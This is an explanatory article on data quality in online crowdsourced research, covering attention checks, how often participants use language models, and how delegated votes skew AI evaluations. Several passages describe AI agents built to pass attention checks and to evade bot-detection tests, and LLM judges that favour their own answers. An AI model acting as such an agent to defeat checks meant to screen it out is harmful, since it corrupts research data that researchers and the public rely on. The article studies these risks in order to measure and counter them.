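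Schmidtová and colleagues had taken the usual precautions. They ran three pilot studies, accepted only native English speakers with approval ratings above 90%, and added a bonus of £4.60 an hour to the base pay of £8 for anyone who passed the checks. The participants' annotations were also poor. When the company's own experts examined 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that participants who couldn't quickly find a fact in the text marked it as unsupported.

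In an earlier and simpler task on the same kind of advertisement, participants only had to say whether it contained an error and of what type. After one attention check, 19 to 22 of the 30 judgments on each advertisement were kept (roughly 63–73%). Adding a second check explains part of the difference, since people who pass each check half the time will pass both only a quarter of the time. The rest could come from the longer texts, the more intricate job of marking exact words, or a different group of participants. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgments may be subjective. That is a broad conclusion from one study, but a requester who sees three quarters of participants fail should look for problems in the task before blaming the participants.

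Both LLMs passed the check, but o3-mini spotted the planted error and missed most of the others. A human participant could also pass an easy check like this one and miss most of the other errors. And if ordinary LLMs can pass, this kind of check can't establish that a person did the task.

The layout of an attention check affects who passes it. In an experiment by YouGov, participants had to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" when asked about politics. Putting a line break between this instruction and the question lowered the pass rate by about seven points, mainly among people with small screens, who may have had to scroll to see the instruction. About 61% of the participants were using phones. The pass rate was also about seven points higher near the end of the eight-minute survey than 30 seconds after the start, although YouGov had expected attention to fade. Two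 studies could therefore report different failure rates even if their participants were equally attentive. Removing participants who fail may also disproportionately remove phone users.

Higher pay does not reliably improve the quality of work. In *Bias in the Loop*, offering extra money to the best performers made no meaningful difference to quality, and most people in the hotel study failed despite the offer of a bonus. A bonus does not make a long text easier to search, though fair pay matters for other reasons.

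Reducing the work each task requires seems more promising. *PlaylistEval* (2026) asked people to compare answers to questions about very long videos. The researchers used an AI model to find the relevant moments, so participants didn't have to watch everything, and underlined the differences between the two answers. One task in ten was a trivial question, and participants passed all 40 of these checks while earning an average of $8.23 an hour. Random clicking would be very unlikely to produce that result. No group worked without the aids, so the study can't show how much they helped. Also, if the model overlooks an important moment, participants will probably overlook it too.

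Telling people about their mistakes has had mixed results. Students in the 2009 study who failed a check could not continue until they passed it, and they read properly afterwards. Blatte and Schaffner only pointed out inconsistent answers, and their participants were no more attentive for the rest of the survey. An early check that participants must repeat until they pass is therefore worth including as training. It shouldn't replace later checks, since someone who reads one paragraph to pass a check may go back to skimming.

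Most design faults are easy to find before a study opens. A few colleagues who have promised to read every word can take the full study on their phones, within participants' time limit. If they fail a check, the check or the task needs to change.

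## How often participants use language models

Ordinary LLMs can pass many attention checks, so researchers have had to measure LLM use in other ways. Estimates of how often participants use an LLM for some of the work range from 1% to 84%, largely because researchers have counted different things on different platforms.

### Three ways an LLM can supply the answers

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three cases that discussions of "AI contamination" tend to merge:

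- A human participant gets help from an LLM, usually with a written answer.
- A person gives an agent (here, an AI system that can operate a web browser) the link to a study and lets it complete the whole thing.
- Agents live inside a managed panel and take study after study, with no human involvement and without the platform noticing.

A participant comparing two chatbots might skim both replies, paste them into ChatGPT and vote for the one it recommends, while a participant who has an agent complete the study doesn't read anything. To stay on a panel for months, an agent would also have to pass the platform's identity checks and build up a credible account. That is much harder than completing one survey, because Prolific and CloudResearch track each account's devices and behaviour across studies.

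*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum between getting help from an LLM and delegating the task to it, with no clear cutoff. Some help is within the rules. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference judgments to train models that score chatbots' answers, let its annotators consult ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other LLMs. That may be sensible when annotators are judging which answer is correct, but the resulting votes should not be treated as unaided human preferences.

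### Estimates of LLM assistance

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate from MTurk in June 2023. The researchers paid 44 participants $1 per summary to condense medical research abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts from summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on 46 new summaries. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as LLM-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. Keystroke records showed that participants had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which gives its labels some support.

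Veselovsky and his co-authors chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for an LLM, so their result is not an estimate of LLM use in crowd work generally. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval around the 46% estimate runs from 31% to 61%.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in three studies run between May and July 2025. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked whether each flagged participant's keystrokes could have produced the final text. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that appeared to come from an LLM or another outside source, even though the studies included measures to deter this.

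The keystrokes can't identify the source, so some of the 9% may have had help from another person. The 9% were more than twice as likely as the other participants to share a location with someone else in the study, which could mean that one person was answering for several accounts. They also outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent. This suggests that they looked up the hard questions and hurried through the rest.

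Xu and Malkin's survey, which found the large gap between MTurk and Prolific, had much smaller samples. The 8% on Prolific was four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The 84% on MTurk was 41 people out of 49, but about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related network addresses, compared with none on Prolific. A few coordinated groups may have produced many of the MTurk answers. If so, the 84% reflects who got into the survey more than the habits of ordinary MTurk workers.

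A much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), used participants' own chat records and also surveyed Prolific participants on whether they had ever used AI on a study. The table includes both sets of results, along with a 2024 survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in which about a third of Prolific participants said they had used an LLM on open-ended questions.

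| Source | Date | Platform and task | Method | Unit counted | LLM use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | MTurk, summarising abstracts | Trained classifier | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | 2024 | Prolific, open-ended questions | Self-report | Participants | 34% |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific, three studies | Keystrokes, checked by hand | 928 participants | About 9% |
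| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey about drones | Copying, pasting and self-report | 50 participants | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | MTurk, same survey | Same | 49 participants | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | July 2026 | Prolific, any study ever | Direct question | 504 participants | 11% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | July 2026 | Prolific, any study ever | Indirect question | 1,996 participants | 14% |
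| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, over 127,000 studies | ChatGPT histories | 408 participants, at least once | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, over 127,000 studies | ChatGPT histories | 712,930 submissions | 1% |

### What the ChatGPT histories contain

In the summer of 2026, Sehgal and colleagues recontacted people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study the previous winter and asked for their Prolific records. The researchers matched the time of each ChatGPT message against the start and end times of each Prolific study, so they could see what people had asked ChatGPT during a study.

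Participants sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1.76%. The researchers then used an LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check those exchanges for content from ChatGPT that could answer any part of the study. The model flagged 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). These include submissions to studies that allowed or required AI.

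The classifier makes mistakes. It agreed with the lead author's hand labels on 88 of 100 overlapping submissions. But its mistakes can't change the overall result much, because even if ChatGPT had helped with all 12,564 submissions, the share would still be under 2%.

The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 people averaged fewer than seven each. Without the heaviest users, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. The published figures imply that even these 21 people showed signs of using ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their own submissions.

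This concentration makes LLM use hard to detect within a single study. A researcher who recruits a heavy user sees that person once, perhaps on a day when they did the work themselves. A platform could detect the pattern by combining evidence from hundreds of studies, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms do so.

Participants used ChatGPT for more than written answers. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved a bounded response, such as a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 57.5% involved free text, with some involving both. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. A preference study without text boxes may therefore still be affected, and Prolific's detector of LLM-written answers screens only open-ended questions.

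These figures don't show that participants are as likely to get help with a choice as with a written answer. The researchers didn't know how many of the 712,930 submissions included questions that called for written answers. If most submissions consisted mainly of choices, participants would be much less likely to get help with any single choice than with a written answer.

Most of the help was brief. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the participant had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time spent on the study. Participants seem to have asked about particular questions instead of handing over the whole task.

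Language model use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and among people who used ChatGPT more in daily life. It was no more common among people who took many studies a day, which is another reason not to exclude frequent participants on that basis alone. The researchers found no clear rise in use over more than three years, although ChatGPT improved greatly in that time.

Clients approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. They had made a payment decision on 60 submissions in which the participant used ChatGPT despite a visible instruction not to use AI, and they paid for all 60. A high approval rating is therefore not evidence that someone works without an LLM. However, researchers sometimes pay participants but discard their data, so the approvals don't show how many of these answers ended up in published results.

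### Who the histories leave out

The 408 people were not a random sample of Prolific's participants. To enter the original study, they had to live in the US, the UK or Canada, have completed more than ten Prolific studies and use ChatGPT at least weekly. Of the 2,884 people who met the ChatGPT requirements, 767 donated their histories, and 425 of those later supplied their Prolific records.

People with something to hide might have refused to share their data. The researchers could check this for the Prolific records, and people who withheld them had used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them. The invitation also didn't mention that the researchers had chosen people because of their donated histories. But the researchers couldn't make the same comparison for the 2,117 eligible people who never donated a history, and someone who regularly used ChatGPT to answer studies had a good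 reason not to donate.

Requiring weekly ChatGPT use raises the estimate, since only about 63% of Prolific participants in a follow-up survey used it that often. The estimate also leaves out other chatbots, which lowers it, because more than three quarters of the 408 also used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month. For the true rate in this group to be 5%, those services would need to have helped with about four times as many additional submissions as ChatGPT did. That seems unlikely for people who use ChatGPT every week, but nobody has measured it.

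The total of 712,930 also includes studies that participants abandoned, ran out of time on or didn't qualify for. These participants may have answered only a few questions, so the rate among completed submissions could be somewhat higher. A history also doesn't show whether someone used ChatGPT's suggestion.

### Why the estimates disagree

The 68% and the 1% come from the same people. The average person in the group had about 1,750 submissions, and someone who uses ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand has an 83% chance of using it at least once over that many submissions. The share of participants who have ever used a language model shows whether the behaviour is familiar to them. To estimate the contamination rate in a study, a researcher needs the share of submissions or answers that involved a language model.

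LLM use also depends on the type of task. The higher Prolific estimates mostly come from studies that asked for written answers, whereas the histories cover everything a participant did on the platform. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported LLM use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third. An LLM saves more effort on a 100-word summary than on a choice between two buttons, so a high rate for summaries is compatible with a low rate overall.

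Self-reports depend on whether people remember and admit what they did. Sehgal and colleagues tried to make admission easier with a list experiment, in which participants say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Some participants' lists also include a statement about having used AI on a Prolific study. If the average count is 1.20 without that statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people must have used AI. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, compared with 11.3% from asking directly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

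Both figures look low compared with the histories. If weekly ChatGPT users across Prolific were like the 408, and nobody else had ever used an LLM on a study, about 43% of participants would have done so at least once. A list experiment can reduce underreporting caused by embarrassment, but not by forgetting, and participants may not remember a single question they asked ChatGPT two years ago. Some may also not have counted a quick question as using AI "to help complete" a study.

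None of the 150 participants in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples admitted using an LLM, although the researchers' criteria flagged a few of them. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because participants were asked about the survey they had just taken. On MTurk, 19 of 49 admitted using an LLM, and 17 of those had already met the criteria based on copying and pasting. Admissions can also be false, because someone who clicks at random will sometimes click "yes".

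Detectors can err in either direction. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of the participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some had clearly used an LLM, including one whose answer contained "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also paste for other reasons. In the 2023 MTurk study, participants pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often text from the original abstract, while the classifier's stricter setting labeled only 15 as LLM-generated. The 45% is therefore better read as an upper limit on LLM use detectable through pasting than as an estimate of how many participants used an LLM.

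Short survey answers are another problem for text detectors. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took real answers from surveys run before 2020 and had LLMs write alternative versions. They scored six existing detectors by how often each ranked an AI response as more suspicious than a human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the LLM did | Best detector's score, lowest to highest across tests |
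|---|---|
| Wrote the answer from the question alone | 0.81–0.93 |
| Polished a human's answer | 0.64–0.74 |
| Completed the survey as an agent imitating a real participant | 0.55–0.68 |

Scores near the bottom of the table are too low for estimating prevalence. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of humans, the best existing detectors caught only 12% of agent-completed surveys on average. They would flag 5.0% of responses in a sample with no agents and 5.7% in a sample where one response in ten came from an agent, so a researcher who saw either result would have almost no idea how many agents had taken the survey.

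For a preference study on Prolific that asks only for choices, it is reasonable to start by assuming 1% contamination from LLM help, well below the 5–10% of junk responses that Sulik expects from online samples. For a study that asks for written paragraphs, a figure closer to 9% is more reasonable. Neither figure applies to MTurk or to a survey exchange.

### Whether an agent can complete a survey

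None of the estimates so far includes autonomous agents. Xu and Malkin looked for browser agents in their samples and found none, but they collected their data before such tools were widely available. When they later tried agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that researchers can't rely on standard attention checks to detect language models. Westwood built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of these checks and gave coherent answers to questions about its supposed income, housing and family.

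The experiment is strong evidence that passing an attention check no longer distinguishes a person from a machine. It doesn't show how many agents are taking paid studies, because the agent didn't have to join a panel or keep an account there. Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, compared taking a survey without those steps to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Westwood wrote that AI fraud was probably already happening but that no precise measure of it existed.

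### Two attempts to count agents

Gordon and colleagues' *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for AI agents in paid samples. Retraction Watch reported that the study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from 12 other companies. The abstract of the revised preprint counts ten platforms instead of 13 companies, and gives 11–16% for MTurk and at most 1% for every other platform.

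The flagged responses on MTurk probably didn't come from modern LLMs. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like the output of the simple scripts that people have used to fill in surveys for decades. When Gordon's team ran three AI chatbots through the survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure.

In a trial, Prolific's detector identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Every flag outside MTurk could therefore have been a mistake, but false alarms can't explain the 16% rate on MTurk. The trial used only five agents, 25 times each. It supports the claim that agents of those kinds were rare, but an agent built to avoid detection might behave differently.

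*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) addressed the false-alarm problem by having 211 people take the survey in person. The researchers, none of whom works for a platform, tried 12 tests and discarded those that many people failed or that the agents passed. They then applied the best five to samples from seven platforms and counted a response as suspicious if it failed any of them. The best single test examined typing and pasting.

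| Sample | Responses | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

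Prolific's 6% is 12 people, of whom about five would have failed even if everyone in the sample had behaved like the people tested in person. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance. MTurk's 41% is far too high for that. (MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so fewer researchers will face this problem in future.)

These percentages are higher than Gordon's partly because the tests can flag people as well as agents. Someone at home might look up an answer or paste in text from a chatbot, which the people tested in person had little chance to do with a research assistant present. The table is therefore better evidence of how the platforms compare than of how many agents are on each one. Both studies found MTurk much worse than Prolific, though they used different detectors and only one received funding from Prolific.

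Some agents could also have escaped the tests. The five tests detected every agent that worked without human help or knowledge of the tests, but they detected ChatGPT Atlas only two thirds of the time when a person assisted it. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that they never detected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody would run such an agent for profit. This is a good reason to doubt that many were taking surveys in 2026, but it would no longer hold if the cost fell below the payment, and it doesn't apply to someone who wants to influence a study's result.

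### The dispute over agents

Westwood's critics accept that agents can complete surveys. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* says the 2025 experiment proved this basic capability exists. The two sides disagree about how much danger it poses to research now, and both have offered evidence that outsiders can't fully inspect.

Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so others can't reproduce the central results. The complaint is fair, although publishing the code would have given people a working tool for survey fraud. Gordon's results have the same weakness because, as Westwood has pointed out, outsiders can't test Prolific's detector. Prolific would also lose business if researchers came to believe that many of its participants were machines. Bradley, its chief executive, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers actually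 use, and the company offers to refund twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent.

The critics are not independent of Gordon's study. Gordon and Rothschild helped write both the study and the critique of Westwood. Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it, and they disclose these ties in the critique. Sulik, who told the Association for Psychological Science that a possible attack isn't necessarily a common one, also helped write the study. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they make the outside evidence from Zhang and colleagues more valuable.

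In a second argument, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own datasets from Prolific, because it showed unusual patterns in reaction times. Their letter, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, appeared in February 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had also published Westwood's experiment. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar task done offline and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded.

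Van der Stigchel's group then accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that the reaction times couldn't establish that bots were already present. But they disputed Chetverikov's argument that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it earned, and provided videos of bots completing three typical behavioural tasks. The group had created these bots just by giving instructions to an AI, which showed that making one takes less skill than Chetverikov had supposed.

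Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to the letter, also in PNAS, arguing that contamination was "real and substantial". They audited one platform using typing speed and pasting, and projected how a result would change if AI had assisted 4.4% of responses. Rothschild and colleagues object that the reply didn't include the survey questions, the sampling method or the analysis, and that ordinary safeguards would have lowered the rate. They also argue that the audit measured people getting help from LLMs, which has little bearing on whether agents are operating in panels. PNAS rejected their response in May 2026, and they published it themselves.

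Rothschild and colleagues want researchers to test whether agents can keep accounts on a real platform, take part repeatedly and avoid detection in numbers large enough to affect results. Westwood's experiment didn't attempt this, and counting suspicious responses can't show whether it is possible, because the count would omit the agents that best avoid detection. Such counts could also go out of date quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he wouldn't feel confident predicting the state of online samples even a couple of months ahead.

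## What language-model use does to preferences and baselines

An agent that completes a whole study and a participant who asks ChatGPT about one question both replace a person's answer with a model's. This adds error to a survey about housing, but in an evaluation of an AI system it also makes the test circular, because the human standard then partly consists of AI judgments. For example, if a developer compares its new chatbot with a rival's and some participants ask the developer's older chatbot which reply is better, the developer would be counting its own model's verdicts as human preferences.

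### More uniform and more positive answers

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) combined a survey of about 800 Prolific participants with a separate comparison of texts. Among the third who had used an LLM on open-ended questions, the most common reason was wanting help to express their thoughts (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). Fewer than 10% of all participants used LLMs very often.

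The comparison was between LLM-generated text and human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The LLM text was more uniform and more positive, particularly when it described social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

The comparison shows what happens when an LLM writes the entire answer. Participants who only ask for better wording should change the data less. But text that participants submitted provides similar evidence. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* used a classifier to sort Prolific participants' summaries of research abstracts. The summaries it labelled as LLM-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. The true difference may be smaller, because selecting texts that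 resemble ChatGPT's writing also selects texts that resemble each other.

In an AI evaluation, uniform and positive LLM answers would hide complaints. If 20% of participants find a chatbot's reply insulting, but a quarter of the sample delegates the question to an LLM that never rates a reply as insulting, the study will record 15%. Delegation can also create false differences between groups, because a group that delegates more often could appear more satisfied with a chatbot than it is. In the Prolific survey, men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people newer to the platform were more likely to report using AI for writing.

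### Which way a delegated vote leans

A participant who delegates a preference judgment to an LLM is using it as a judge, so research on LLM judges suggests which way the resulting votes would lean. This is an inference, because the studies below tested models with prompts written by researchers, whereas a participant might just paste in two replies, ask which is better, and then ignore the advice.

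LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did.

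Comparing the ranks that different models give the same answer separates bias from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other models also usually ranked them first, so most of that figure reflects good answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's high ranking of its own answers instead points to bias. Its answers won 89.5% of head-to-head comparisons when it did the ranking, but the published figures imply that they won only about 48% when the other seven models did.

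If people also preferred Sol's answers 48% of the time, and one participant in ten delegated to Sol, its recorded win rate would rise to 52%, and it would appear to beat the average competitor instead of losing to it. With 1% delegation, about the rate estimated from the ChatGPT histories for Prolific studies as a whole, the win rate would rise by only 0.4 points. Sol was the most biased of the eight judges. The average bias of 1.22 positions equals about 17 percentage points of win rate, because each position in a list of eight means beating one more of seven competitors.

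Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent self-preference, which fell slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias among four families of older open-weight models (models whose files are public). Judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. They also found those answers more predictable, word by word, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

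*UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting biased judges, reports that self-preference on one set of questions ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. Researchers can estimate how delegation would affect their study by giving its comparisons to the most popular chatbots and recording the votes. The share of votes for model A is a reasonable estimate of *b*, the rate at which contaminated responses pick A.

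Longer answers would probably rank higher whichever chatbot participants used to judge them. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better after Ansari and colleagues accounted for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their better ranks, but the doctors' review that could settle this was incomplete. People often favour longer answers too, so participants who delegate their judgements to a chatbot might strengthen a bias that a crowdsourced study already has.

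LLM judges may also favour an answer because of its position. The judges that Awuni and colleagues tested chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of their verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the two answers. Current chatbots may be less sensitive to order. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise but doesn't reduce self-preference or a preference for longer answers, because those don't depend on where an answer appears.

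### Agreement without independence

Researchers often treat agreement between participants as a sign of good data. Delegation can raise agreement without making the votes any more valid.

Suppose two participants who judge independently agree 60% of the time, and half of all participants delegate to one model that always gives the same answer to the same question. A quarter of pairs will consist of two delegators, who always agree. If the other pairs, whether mixed or entirely human, still agree 60% of the time, overall agreement rises to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. This increase provides no information about what people prefer, because the model agrees with a person only as often as another person would.

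| Share who delegate | Two participants agree | The model agrees with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 60.4% | 64% |
| 30% | 63.6% | 72% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |

At low levels of delegation, agreement barely changes, so a normal agreement rate doesn't rule delegation out. At high levels, filtering participants by agreement mostly removes people who answered for themselves. When half the participants delegate, each delegator agrees with the others about 80% of the time, while everyone else agrees with the others 60% of the time. Suppose a researcher dropped the fifth of participants with the lowest agreement, and all of them had answered for themselves. The delegators' share would grow from 50% to 62.5%, but the filter would appear to have worked because agreement would rise to about 76%.

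The last column of the table shows the result of validating an LLM judge against the same votes. With 50% delegation, the judge agrees with participants 80% of the time, while participants agree with one another 70% of the time. The judge seems to represent human opinion better than a human does, but it is partly being compared with itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) makes the broader criticism that researchers validate LLM judges mainly by their correlation with human judgments, without establishing that those judgments are valid.

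Real validation studies report this pattern. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots support human agency, 468 Prolific participants assessed 900 replies. The LLM judge, o3, agreed with the participants' average score at 0.583, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual participants agreed with the average of the others at only 0.320. Delegation probably explains little of this gap, because delegation rates on Prolific are low. Careless or inexpert participants would also produce a gap, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the two agreement figures alone.

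Agreement statistics may fail to reveal an LLM among human annotators, even when a researcher looks for one. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with an LLM and tested whether agreement within the group stayed nearly the same. It did for film ratings, but for political fact-checks the researchers couldn't establish that agreement was equivalent with and without the LLM.

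If participants delegated to different models, it would probably help only a little. *TaP* (2025) checked preference labels on 300 samples and found that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while different LLMs agreed more than 90% of the time. If delegated answers in the example agreed 90% of the time instead of always, overall agreement would still be 67.5%.

Models also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers calculated that the three judges together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared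 more errors, but using different developers made almost no difference among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

Different models also write similar answers. According to The Decoder's report on *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of models' answers to open-ended requests, answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were 81% similar on average. Both began a product description with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two participants who used these models could therefore appear to have reached the same opinion independently.

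### An experiment with human annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how AI suggestions affect agreement and validation. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to label quotations from community conversations, with five people labelling each quotation. The main test used 200 quotations from New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Some participants worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

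| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score against the human majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The accuracy score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of GPT-4's labels that the human majority also chose with the share of the majority's labels that GPT-4 found. GPT-4's suggestions were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the human labels it was scored against. Conclusions about the speakers changed as well. Participants found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked alone, and 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions.

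The participants who saw suggestions weren't rushing. They took at least as long as the others and failed comprehension questions about as often. Telling them the suggestions came from AI didn't stop them from following the suggestions, so disclosure is a weak safeguard.

The researchers gave the suggestions to everyone in a group, unlike in secret delegation, where people choose to consult a chatbot. Those people might follow it more closely, or only when they are unsure. The experiment also concerned topic labels and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparison had no expert labels, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 corrected people or misled them. But the result makes it hard to argue that people will keep their own standards as long as they make the final decision.

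### Human baselines with and without AI

Guessing lowers a human baseline, but delegating the task to a capable model raises it. Suppose people working alone score 60% on a test and a model scores 95%. If 30% of participants submit the model's answers, the baseline becomes 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 95%, or 70.5%.

An AI system that scores 65% would then appear to do worse than people, although it beats people working alone by five points. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, this error could make a model seem less concerning than it is. The lead over people of the model that scores 95% would also shrink, from 35 points to 24.5. If a study used its top tenth of participants to estimate skilled human performance, it would mostly be reporting the model's score. Something similar may have happened in Asher and colleagues' keystroke study, where participants who appeared to submit outside text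 outscored the rest.

A baseline in which people use AI is legitimate if the researchers intend it. An unaided baseline measures what people can do by themselves, which is the comparison most claims of "super-human" performance imply. An aided baseline measures what people can do with the tools they have at work, and it suits a company deciding whether an AI system could replace its current process. The 70.5% in the example measures neither, because it depends on how many participants happened to break the rules.

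Researchers who want an aided baseline should give all participants the same tools and record the versions, since the baseline will rise as the tools improve. Those tools should normally exclude the system under test. Otherwise, participants can copy its answers, and a small gap between people and the system will be hard to interpret.

Annotators can also use LLMs openly when judging preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses the term "human annotation" for a process in which annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an LLM run code to see whether it worked. They could not rely entirely on an LLM and were responsible for the final choice.

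### When assistance improves the data

LLM help can make answers more accurate, which is the case for allowing it. Summaries that the classifier labelled as LLM-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the original abstracts, compared with 31.2% for the others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared LLMs and crowdworkers with the human coders in 14 published papers. The LLMs agreed with those coders more closely than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the papers, and average agreement was 0.329 for LLMs and 0.199 for crowdworkers.

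This argument holds when a question has a right answer and the researcher only wants to know what it is. If a company needs to know which of 10,000 support messages mention a refund, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model found them, as long as someone checks the error rate. It may be cheaper to run the model directly and pay people to check a sample.

The argument for LLM-assisted labeling is weaker when the labels will be used to grade an AI system. Because models share errors, an assisted participant may accept the same false statement the system produced, and the study would then count a mistake as a success. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. Evaluators therefore need some labels from people who checked the facts without an LLM, even if most labels are assisted.

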